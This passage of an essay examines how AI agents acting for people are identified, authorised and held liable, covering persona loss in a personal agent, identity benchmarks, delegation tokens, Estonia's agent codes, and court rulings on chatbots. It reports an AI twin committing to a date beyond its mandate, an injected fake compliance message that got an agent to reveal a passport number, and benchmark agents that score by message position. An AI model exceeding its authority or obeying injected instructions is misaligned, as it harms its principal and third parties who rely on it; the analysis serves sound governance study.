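*Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta defends Muse's explicit conversations with adults in general. Meta has backed down over real people's images before. In July it introduced a feature that generated pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account when a user tagged them, then withdrew it within days, according to *Meta Kills Instagram AI Deepfake Feature After Backlash* (Torres, 2026). Reuters had earlier found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's services that used celebrities' names and likenesses without consent. Users made many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three.

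The people copied had to find out and complain afterwards. Meta could instead let Muse play a living person only if that person had registered permission. This broad rule would also stop someone from rehearsing a difficult talk with their manager, and it would block much satire. Requiring permission only for sexual role play would have covered Vanniall's case while restricting much less, if the rule also applied to "fictional" copies of real people.

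### What the law gives

Muse can imitate a person and can phone a business, though there is no sign that it has phoned a business while imitating someone. The laws that protect a person's likeness deal almost entirely with the imitation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and to object to some uses. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these rights are hard to use against a twin when the problem is something the model has inferred rather than an entry in a database. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions cover only some decisions made without human involvement. They would not apply if a manager read that Maya's twin classed her as timid and quietly gave her less responsibility. Erasing a twin's data does not cancel a promise the twin has already made. The regulation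 also does not cover the dead, though member states can add their own rules.

In the United States, the right of publicity, which No Doubt used against Activision, comes from state law and differs between states. The draughtsman might have a claim if his old firm charged clients to consult his twin. Bratt says a former employee could argue that the firm is exploiting a "professional persona". The draughtsman's case would probably be weaker if the firm used the twin only for internal questions, because the right mainly concerns commercial use.

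Some states have added laws on digital replicas. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, applies to contract terms that let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. New York and Illinois have passed similar rules, although MPA calls California the only state with one. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added the voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. California's law covers voices and visual likenesses, so it would not protect an employee whose twin only writes, as Skellett's does.

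Congress is considering a national right that would protect the voice and visual likeness of all Americans, not just performers (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). It would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law. Even if it does, its protection of voice and visual likeness would not cover a twin that only writes convincingly in someone's style.

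Denmark's bill has also taken longer than planned. An earlier draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October and hoped it would apply from the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports. It would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. Satire would remain legal, but Stampe admits that courts will find it hard to decide what counts as satire.

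The Danish rule would sit in copyright law, although it does not create a copyright in the usual sense. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) explains that under EU law, anyone who reports illegal content to a platform has to say why it is illegal, and the new right would give them a reason to cite. The draft Karttunen examined protects people for 50 years after death, but platforms would have to block content only in Denmark. Some experts doubt that a new right is needed and would prefer better enforcement of existing laws, which already cover identity theft and the commercial use of someone's picture. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* adds that the draft carried no criminal penalties, so the injured person would have to sue in the civil courts.

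The draft applies to imitations made available to the public. Vanniall's copy appeared in a private chat, so she might have had no post to report, and a twin that serves only one office could escape the rule too. *Copyright or personality rights* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) describes the protection as covering imitations of physical traits, which would leave out a twin that copies only how someone writes or decides.

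None of these likeness laws would have helped the architect. She had agreed to a twin with her name and a voice close to hers, so the twin broke no rule about likeness when it accepted 3 March. Her licence with the company that sold her the twin could give her some protection if it listed the acts she permits as well as the uses of her voice and face. If the licence allowed the twin to discuss dates but not to accept them, she could at least complain of a breach.

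## Establishing which agent acted and on whose authority

To claim a breach, the architect would have to show that her twin accepted 3 March and that its instructions at the time did not allow it to. The company that sold her the twin could reply that she had changed the instructions, that somebody else had used her account, or that the agent that took the call was no longer her twin. The last reply could be true, because an agent can lose its assigned identity and go on working under the same name.

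### An agent that stopped being Paul

Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that an agent's memory is mostly stored text put back into the prompt. So is its persona, and the harness can leave out either one.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes how a personal agent called Paul temporarily stopped answering as Paul in February 2026. The agent ran on a version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on the chat service Discord. A timer also prompted it regularly to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these checks, the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent referred to Paul as somebody else and said it couldn't message the user on Discord, even though they were talking there. When the user contradicted it, it went back to answering as Paul.

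The fault was in the code around the model, which supplied the persona when it started a session but not when it resumed one. Fraile Navarro had first guessed that the repetitive checks made the model gradually lose the persona, but replaying them, including the exact conversation from the incident, produced no failures in 46 attempts. Fraile Navarro then confirmed the cause by recording what the program sent to the model. The standing instruction shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, and the missing part held the persona, the instructions for the checks and the details of the chat channel. The conversation history was still complete, so the model could read about Paul but no longer had the instruction to act as Paul.

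The main experiment used 60 new sessions with the same model. The program supplied the persona on every turn in 20 sessions and only on the first turn in the other 40. Each session ran between one and 15 automatic checks before a human message arrived. None of the sessions with the persona on every turn failed. Of the 40 sessions with the persona only on the first turn, 37 failed in at least one of three ways: the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the chat channel, or answered the human with the code meant for the automatic checks. These failures included all ten sessions with only one check. Supplying the persona again with the human's message prevented the failure in all ten sessions where it was tried.

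Conversation could also keep the agent in its persona for a while. The failure appeared in none of 20 sessions in which the agent's latest exchange was a conversation with a human, full of references to its persona, rather than an automatic check. An agent with this fault might behave perfectly while its owner is trying it out, then lapse overnight. The comparison changed both who was talking and what they talked about, so it can't show which mattered.

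The failure was often hard to see. Contradicting the agent restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who the user was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their persona. Fraile Navarro had revised the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar gap, none of 18 against 15 of 17. In ten further sessions, the greeting left out the name Paul. The replies seemed normal, but all ten agents called themselves Claude when asked.

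The study covers one model and one set-up, and it compressed the timed checks into short sessions. Someone else independently reported the same fault three months after the incident. OpenClaw's developers have since changed the default, but an older mode still works the old way.

Third parties might care about the limits on what Paul may do, though most would not care whether it knew its own name. The architect's instruction "do not commit to dates" would probably sit in the same block of text as her twin's persona, and a fault like this one would remove both. She would be left with a general assistant that had access to her email account and a long history of acting for her, but no longer had that instruction. Fraile Navarro did not test whether agents in this state break their limits. A limit built into the harness, such as the lack of a payment tool, would survive the fault.

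### Knowing a name and using it

A persona can be present in the prompt and still have little effect. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, September 2026) presents a benchmark that compares what agents know about their assigned identity with what they do with it. Zhao and Zhao invented 16 profiles, each with a name, an origin, a mission, values, working habits and rules about who may change them. They installed each profile in agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6 and gave each agent 32 tests, for a total of 1,536 answers. Each test began in a new conversation, and the agent loaded its identity from a file.

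Each profile included a "direct parent", an earlier identity from which the agent descended. The agents named this parent in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in just one of 48 when asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. Only 14 of these descriptions included the agent's full name, while 39 included the label of the software it ran in.

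The wording of the question explains much of this apparently serious lapse. In a follow-up, when Zhao and Zhao explicitly asked eight of the profiles for the name, the parent and the form of address, seven answers contained all three, compared with none before. People asked where they come from don't usually name a predecessor either. Still, the result shows that a fact in an agent's file may have no effect on what it tells a stranger.

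Two other scores matter more for accountability. An agent should ignore a stranger who tells it that it is now somebody else, and it should accept a change from whoever has the right to make one. The three models' average scores ranged from 53% to 70% for resisting false claims about their identity, and from 52% to 89% for handling changes. An AI judge gave these scores, and a different judge put the overall average 12.5 points lower on the half of the answers it marked. The test also placed all the authorised changes in system messages and all the unauthorised ones in user messages, so an agent could score well by noticing where a message appeared without considering who had sent it.

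Neither study followed an agent through a change of model, which is probably the most common way for an agent to change. Zhao and Zhao suggest running the same profile and tests before and after. The architect could do this on a small scale by keeping 20 questions, some of them about the twin's limits, and asking them again whenever the developer updates the model. Replika's users noticed the change in their companions at once because they talked to them every day. The architect needs such a routine more than they did because her clients talk to her twin more than she does.

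### How much continuity a third party needs

Natangelo proposes five conditions for an AI system to count as the same conversation partner over time. It has to remember important facts, keep its goals, correct its own mistakes permanently, keep its voice and positions consistent, and stay in its role. A user who mentions a food allergy in one session should not have to repeat it four sessions later when planning meals. Natangelo argues that current designs cannot meet all five conditions, and that making models larger won't change this. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment.

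These conditions are about right for a companion or a therapist, but the architect's client needs less. He has a promise about 3 March, and it makes little difference to him whether the twin remembers it or even still exists. Similarly, a customer whose sofa is late doesn't lose her claim because the clerk who took the order has left. The client needs the promise to be linked to a principal who can keep it, whatever the law eventually counts as one AI.

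Someone who investigates the promise needs a different kind of continuity, because she has to establish which model, instructions and memories produced it. She can establish this even if all of them changed the next day, as long as somebody kept the old versions.

An agent's own account of itself does not establish which agent acted or on whose authority. Anyone who copies Paul's persona file can run an agent that answers to the name Paul, and a perfect score on the benchmark would not help a stranger tell the copy from the original. Zhao and Zhao state clearly that they measure behaviour and do not authenticate anyone.

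### A permission that a stranger can check

The second question, who authorised the act, has a more developed technical answer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed what it is doing. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for signing in and sharing access online. For example, someone can already let a calendar service read her airline bookings without giving it her password. The service instead receives a token, a piece of data that grants limited access.

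The design also relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given signature, but anyone can check it, and the check fails if somebody has altered the signed text.

Suppose the architect wants her agent to book a return flight to Lisbon. She first signs in to an identity provider, such as her email company or a government service, to get a token confirming who she is. She then registers the agent with the same provider, which creates a second token containing the agent's identifier and anything a third party should know about the agent, such as its limitations.

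Next she signs a delegation token, which is the new element in the design. Hers might contain these terms:

| Term | What she allows |
|---|---|
| Task | One return flight to Lisbon, with extras |
| Where | One named booking service |
| Limit | £300 in total |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Withdrawal | An address where the service can check that she has not cancelled |

The token also carries a short code computed from each of the other two tokens. If anyone tries to use her permission with a different agent, the codes won't match.

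On Wednesday the agent finds a flight for £240 and presents the tokens. The booking service checks the signatures, the codes and the expiry time, and confirms that she has not withdrawn the permission. Then it checks the money:

spent so far + price ≤ limit

Since 0 + 240 is less than 300, the service charges the card it already holds for her. The agent never receives the card number. The service logs the time, the agent's identifier, the permission it relied on, the flight and the price.

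An hour later the agent tries to add a suitcase for £75. This would bring the total to £315, which is over the token's limit, so the service refuses whatever reasons the agent gives. The architect can sign a new token with a higher limit or go without the suitcase. If the trip is cancelled, she withdraws the permission at the provider, and the next check fails.

She could have pasted her card number into the agent's instructions and told it to stay under £300. Then only the model would have enforced the limit, and the booking service would have had no information about it. Telling the other side about an agent's limits is also useful when no money is involved. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that cannot process video but logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The portal then treats a specialist's recorded assessment as reviewed. If the agent's token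 had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to watch the recording.

### Stolen tokens and misled agents

A thief who copies the architect's delegation token and the agent's secret key can impersonate the agent. The token's narrow terms limit him to spending the remaining £60 on extras from one booking service until Friday evening, whereas a stolen card number might have cost her thousands. But the log will show a valid token and her agent's identifier, so she will find it harder to prove that the purchase was not hers. Withdrawing the permission helps only once she has noticed the theft, and only if the service checks for withdrawals at every purchase instead of once a day.

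Where the key is stored matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. In Liu's negotiation tests, a message posing as a compliance check got an agent to reveal a passport number, and a similar message could extract a key from the text that the model reads. A harness that keeps the key out of that text and signs on the agent's behalf avoids this.

Often the thief doesn't need a key. If he can persuade the agent to buy a ticket the architect doesn't want, and the purchase is within the agent's limits, every check will pass because the agent and its permission are both genuine. The booking service can therefore correctly establish who acted and on whose authority without preventing the unwanted purchase.

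### When agents hire other agents

The architect's agent might pass the job to a specialist travel agent, which might use a third program to watch prices and pay at the right moment. If each passes on her token, the booking service can't tell which of the three made the purchase. It would be better for each agent to sign a new token for the next one, attached to the token it received and granting no broader authority. For example, if her agent can spend up to £300, it might let the travel agent spend up to £280 on the flight, and the travel agent might let the price watcher spend up to £250 until Thursday. The service can then follow the signatures back to the architect, and when she withdraws her permission, all the permissions that depend on it should lapse.

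The sums need care. Suppose her agent hires two travel agents and gives each a limit of £300, intending to use whichever finds the better fare. Neither breaks its limit if both of them book, but she has spent up to £600. To prevent this, the limits of helpers *a*, *b* and *c* that are working at the same time have to satisfy

limit *a* + limit *b* + limit *c* ≤ her limit

or else somebody has to keep a running total across all of them. The company that issued her card is in a good position to do that, because it sees every payment. No single shop does.

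Agents that work together also need to check each other's identities. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent, where an impostor could submit claims in the hospital's name. These checks would stop the impostor, but they would not stop the real hospital from claiming for treatment it never gave.

### Permissions wider than the intention

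South and colleagues distinguish between limiting the resources an agent may use, such as folders, accounts or websites, and limiting the tasks it may perform. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits without interpreting anything. Task limits are closer to what people mean, but they are hard to define, and a model may read "sensitive data" differently from the person who wrote it. South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. In their proposal, a user states her wishes in plain language, a model turns them into exact rules, and she reviews the result.

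In one example, a user lets an agent work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in anything financial, and the model blocks a folder named "financials2023". The user then has to notice any financial folder the model failed to block. If the salaries are in a folder called "admin", the rules look right but still give the agent access to them. Asking the user about every doubtful folder would catch this, as long as she still read the requests.

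Booking the Lisbon flight suits this system unusually well, because a price is a number and a purchase is a distinct event. Even so, the agent could stay within every term and still book a 5 a.m. flight with a nine-hour stopover.

A list of permitted resources is poorly suited to the architect's original problem. Her twin needed access to a call with the client. Software can check that the twin has permission to join the call, but it can't reliably check whether saying "yes, that should be fine" commits her to a date. Her mandate didn't make clear whether the twin could accept a schedule or only discuss one, and a list of resources doesn't distinguish between the two.

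She and the client could get round this by agreeing that no date counts until one of them confirms it through a shared calendar, which accepts a confirmation only with a token that covers dates. Nothing the twin said on the phone would then commit her to a date. The arrangement would also affect what the client could reasonably believe about the twin's powers, and so its apparent authority. But it only works between people who have set it up beforehand, which a client ringing for the first time will not have done.

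### Logs without reasons

The booking service's log shows that the agent bought a £240 flight on Wednesday with a valid permission. It doesn't show why the agent chose that flight over one at £190. Asking the agent won't settle the question, since the reason it gives may not be the real one.

Paul's case illustrates which records help. The chat transcript showed a long run of dull checks followed by a strange reply, which pointed to the wrong cause. Fraile Navarro found the right one by using a backup that had preserved the session, the persona files and the source code from the time of the incident, and then recording exactly what the program sent to the model. The messages that users saw could also mislead. Of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment, the delivery software of the time would have discarded nine, leaving the user with no reply. It would have delivered another 19 after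 removing the code that revealed the fault.

A log for an agent that acts for somebody should therefore hold the model's exact version, the full text it received, its reply and any tool it asked for. These records don't include the reason for a decision, but an investigator can use them to test a possible one. She could rerun the step in which the twin made its promise, 20 times with the same model and text, then 20 times more without the client's old emails. If the twin accepted the date 18 times in the first set and three times in the second, the old emails very probably led it to accept. Nobody can run this test on a human employee, because an employee's past state of mind can't be recreated.

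The method fails if the developer has retired the model. It is also intrusive, because a full log contains everything the client told the architect, including anything he assumed would stay private. If only the architect keeps the log, the client has to trust her copy. South and colleagues let a delegation token include the address of an audit log where services that deal with the agent can record what it did. A client who used such a log would have his own record to compare with the architect's.

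### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to write a simple part of this into law. Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced in June 2026 that the country would be the first to create a digital identity for AI agents. He argued that it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights" (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* outlines a broad plan for AI to act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits that others could verify and audit.

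In *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of the design, Ilves (2026) thinks nearly all the foreign headlines announcing legal rights for bots missed the point. Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which appears on invoices and class lists and isn't secret. The code identifies them, but anyone who wants to act under it also needs an ID card or phone with a PIN. Public systems record who may act for whom, with what scope and until when. When an accountant files a company's taxes under her own login, the tax authority can see that she is not the owner. If software files them with the owner's login, the tax authority can't distinguish it from the owner.

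In the design that Ilves describes, a person could request a second code, probably beginning with 9, that marks the acts of her software. The code would stay the same however often she changed programs, and dozens of agents could work through it. It would therefore show whose agent acted but not which one, which is probably enough for the tax authority. If one of the architect's three agents filed a false declaration, the state would contact her, and she would have to search her own logs to find out which agent had filed it.

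Estonia's bill is narrower than the original plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. This leaves out organisational agents, although a customer contacted by an agent claiming to represent an airline arguably has more need to check than a tax office does. Delovye Vedomosti, an Estonian business paper, reported that the government allowed 12 days for consultation. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent in 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, but *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved it on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act. It does not appear to have become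 law yet.

Cybernetica's main objection is that registering an agent does not make it secure. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, argues that an agent also needs a way to prove its identity and sign documents that is as strong as a human's ID card. If an agent had broad powers but weaker methods, attackers would target it instead of the card. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, describes the more modest aim of helping people distinguish themselves from machines that act in their name.

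The objection seems right about anything beyond that aim. If the new code is as public as the personal code, quoting it proves nothing, and services will have to demand a signature with it. Even the modest aim depends on owners choosing to use the code, because an agent that uses its owner's card and PIN will still look like its owner. Owners may have good reason to use it. The architect, for example, would like her bank's records to show that her software, not she, approved a payment. Estonia's information system authority (RIA) points out in *Reason Reserve / Aruait* that the country already has a system for verifying who may represent whom, but that AI agents require further agreements about how software may act for someone. Reaching those agreements is likely to be harder than issuing the codes.

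### Traceable without being named

A system that connects every act to a person also builds a record of that person. If the architect's agent shows the same identifier to the airline, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three can combine their records of her. Her identity provider may also learn that she uses all three, because each asks it to confirm her tokens. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life, and consider a type of credential that reveals only what a transaction requires. For example, the airline needs her name, but a shop selling her a lamp only needs to know that it will be paid.

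*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. When the holder joins a website, the credential produces a pseudonym for that site alone. The site can tell if the holder tries to join twice, but it can't link this pseudonym to those the holder uses on other sites, even with the issuer's help. The scheme depends on issuers that check people offline, and on cryptography that AI systems cannot break.

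She could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. In an example from Adler and colleagues, a marketplace finds that AI assistants are posting offers for users who may not exist. It then marks the assistants that have a real person behind them, without learning who the person is. If one of them cheats, the marketplace suspends the credential behind it, and the owner can't return under a new name. The marketplace could also see when several bidders belong to one person. Otherwise, a buyer could send several agents with low offers to convince the bicycle seller that her price was too high.

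This would help the town council that received 5,000 letters from each side about a warehouse. If the town issued the credentials, the council could accept one letter per resident without asking for names. It still could not tell whether a resident had thought about the warehouse or had let her agent write the letter without direction. A resident could also lend her credential to the developer, but he would have to persuade residents one at a time.

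A pseudonym is much less use to someone who has lost money. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a person harmed by an agent can sue its principal only if she can find out who that is, and a personhood credential alone does not identify the principal. Suspension removes a dishonest seller from only one site. That may be enough of a deterrent when people pay for a bicycle on collection, but the architect's client has to pay for an idle builder and needs a name and address to sue.

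A credential that hides its holder until a court orders the issuer to reveal her would protect anonymity less than a personhood credential, whose issuer is meant to be unable to trace her at all. The difference would matter a great deal to government critics in a country where the courts do as the government tells them. A marketplace could instead collect its sellers' legal names separately and release them only on a court's order, so that only people who sell there would risk being identified.

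What an agent has to reveal could then depend on what it is doing. An agent commenting on a warehouse need only prove that each letter comes from a different resident, and one buying a lamp needs a payment that will clear. An agent that makes promises other people will rely on when spending money, as the architect's twin did, should be able to show who its principal is and what the principal has authorised it to do.

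Some people will object that nobody should need a credential to send an agent shopping. Adler and colleagues expect that voluntary schemes may not stay voluntary in practice, because once trustworthy users verify their agents, an unverified agent looks suspicious. They consider this an advantage because it exposes bad actors without compelling anyone to verify. But suspicion would also fall on people who lack the documents to get a credential or who distrust every available issuer, and their agents would be treated worse for reasons unrelated to honesty. Having several issuers would reduce the problem, as would letting people without a credential deal with a human, if the shop still has human staff.

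## Who is bound and who pays under existing law

The architect's client knows who she is and where to find her, but he still has to show that the promise her AI twin made binds her. If it does, she must deliver the drawings by 3 March or compensate him for the delay. Contract law and the law of agency govern that claim. If the promise doesn't bind her, he may still have a claim, mostly under tort law, against somebody whose carelessness left him paying an idle builder. Tort law covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract.

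### Four rules about human representatives

The law of agency developed around people who act for others, and four of its rules settle many disputes about what such a person has done.

*Actual authority* is the power a principal gives a legal agent by instruction, including whatever the legal agent can reasonably take the instruction to cover. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. She hasn't named a courier, so her legal agent can reasonably choose UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 if the post has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself, which an AI agent couldn't do because it has no money.

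*Apparent authority* rests on what the principal led a third party reasonably to believe, so it can outlast actual authority. Suppose the architect has let a junior colleague agree dates with the client for two years and then privately tells the colleague to stop. The client does not know this, so he can hold the architect to the next date the colleague agrees.

*Ratification* is a principal's later acceptance of an act she had not authorised. If the colleague promises 3 March without permission, and the architect finds out and bills the client for rush work, she has accepted the promise and can't keep the fee without also keeping to the date.

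Under the rule of *imputed knowledge*, a principal counts as knowing what her legal agent knows, if that knowledge matters to the agent's job. If a customer tells a furniture salesman that her doorway is 70 cm wide and he sells her a sofa that won't fit through it, the shop can't claim it didn't know the width.

### Tool or legal agent?

Deborah DeMott, the law professor responsible for drafting the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues that an AI agent is not a legal agent. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) sets out her argument from *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) and disputes part of it. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another and can be liable for any resulting losses, which requires assets. Software meets none of these conditions, and only a legislature could make it a legal person. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent, however independently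 it runs, an "instrumentality", a tool that one company builds and somebody else uses.

DeMott still sees a use for apparent authority. A company that presents a tool to the public as able to deal on its behalf leads people to rely on the tool, though they cannot read its instructions. If the tool departs from those instructions, apparent authority gives a court a reason to hold the company responsible.

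Mik objects that if the agent is only a tool, apparent authority adds nothing, because the user is already responsible for what the agent does. Mik also objects that the doctrine presupposes that the third party sees two entities, a principal and somebody acting for it. Mik doubts that a shopper dealing with a bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon.

The second objection depends on how the principal presents the agent. A passenger writing to Air India's AI.g probably thinks of it as the airline. When Grok Bot calls a broadband company, it says it is a virtual assistant calling for a customer, so the company knows that the agent and the customer are separate. The architect's client thought he was hearing the architect herself. He doesn't need apparent authority, because the test in ordinary contract law is what her conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe, and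 she had sent a twin that spoke in her voice to the meeting. If the twin had disclosed what it was, he would have had to consider what it was allowed to promise. Apparent authority may therefore become more useful as more agents disclose what they are.

The two routes often lead to the same result, because both protect only reasonable beliefs. If the client knew the architect had forbidden her twin to accept dates, neither route would help him.

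Whether AI agents count as legal agents matters more for imputed knowledge. DeMott warns that if they did, their principals might be treated as knowing every material fact the software had processed. That could simplify lawsuits, because a customer would not have to prove which employee knew what. Mik is wary of applying the rule to AI, since it concerns what people know, and nobody can easily extract what a model has stored in its internal settings.

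That difficulty is smaller for a persistent agent because it keeps most of its memory as text. If the client told the twin that he was about to book a builder, he can point to the line in the transcript. A harder case would be a safety problem that AI.g could have worked out from a month of passengers' messages that no employee had read together. If the law treated the airline as knowing about the problem, it would reward companies that keep fewer records.

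Other scholars take more from agency law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify problems. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. These are questions about implied authority and delegation, which courts have long dealt with in cases about human agents. Kolt is less confident about the usual remedies of monitoring and penalties, which may not work on software that acts very fast and can't be interpreted.

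Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to specify the harms to avoid and leave much of the solution to engineers. They want websites to deal with agents through interfaces that accept only certain requests, rather than have the law punish an agent for exceeding its authority as it might punish a person. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal, which they find missing from current methods.

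This is compatible with most of DeMott's position, since Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly to software. DeMott warns about borrowing it selectively. If a court calls a chatbot an "agent" in order to bind the company, the next litigant may ask it to apply the rest of the doctrine, including imputed knowledge.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications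 after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee and Moffatt had discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

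Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

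The claim succeeded as *negligent misrepresentation*, a tort. This required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers worked out what both flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, with taxes and charges, and subtracted the total from what he thought Moffatt had paid:

$1,630.36 − ($474.23 + $505.25) = $650.88

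With interest and fees, the award came to $812.02. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, so the tribunal seems to have made an arithmetic error that cost Moffatt ten dollars.

The tribunal awarded damages for misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's offer, because it never found a contract on those terms. Such damages should put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. But he used the bereavement fare as the flights' market value, so the award was about the same as if the offer had been binding.

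The decision carries little weight as precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's small claims court, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing to test the arguments. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which submitted neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company with a clear warning inside the chat might have a stronger defence.

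Still, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the reasoning as an incremental step from earlier cases, which had held people liable for automated tools that they programmed in advance.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

A German court has since rejected a similar defence. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 by the Regional Court of Munich on the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court held Google directly liable and called the summaries Google's "own statements".

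In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case about a comparable falsehood. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors, soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Warnings may count for more when the reader goes on to check the claim, which a customer asking an airline about its own fares has less reason to do.

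The most important American ruling so far concerns hacking law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to interact with Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, Amazon won an order stopping the assistant.

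The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court read "whoever" to mean a person and reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on a product whose servers contacted Amazon directly.

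On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The August decision also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ under the same hacking statute, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

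None of these courts treated the AI as a separate party that could be held responsible, but they did not all attribute its conduct to the same party. Air Canada and Google were held responsible for software they offered to the public, while the Ninth Circuit attributed the assistant's access to the shopper who used it. Calling a personal agent a tool does not settle whose tool it is, since there are at least two candidates, its user and its developer.

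### Contracts that software makes

Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without a human reviewing it at the time. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

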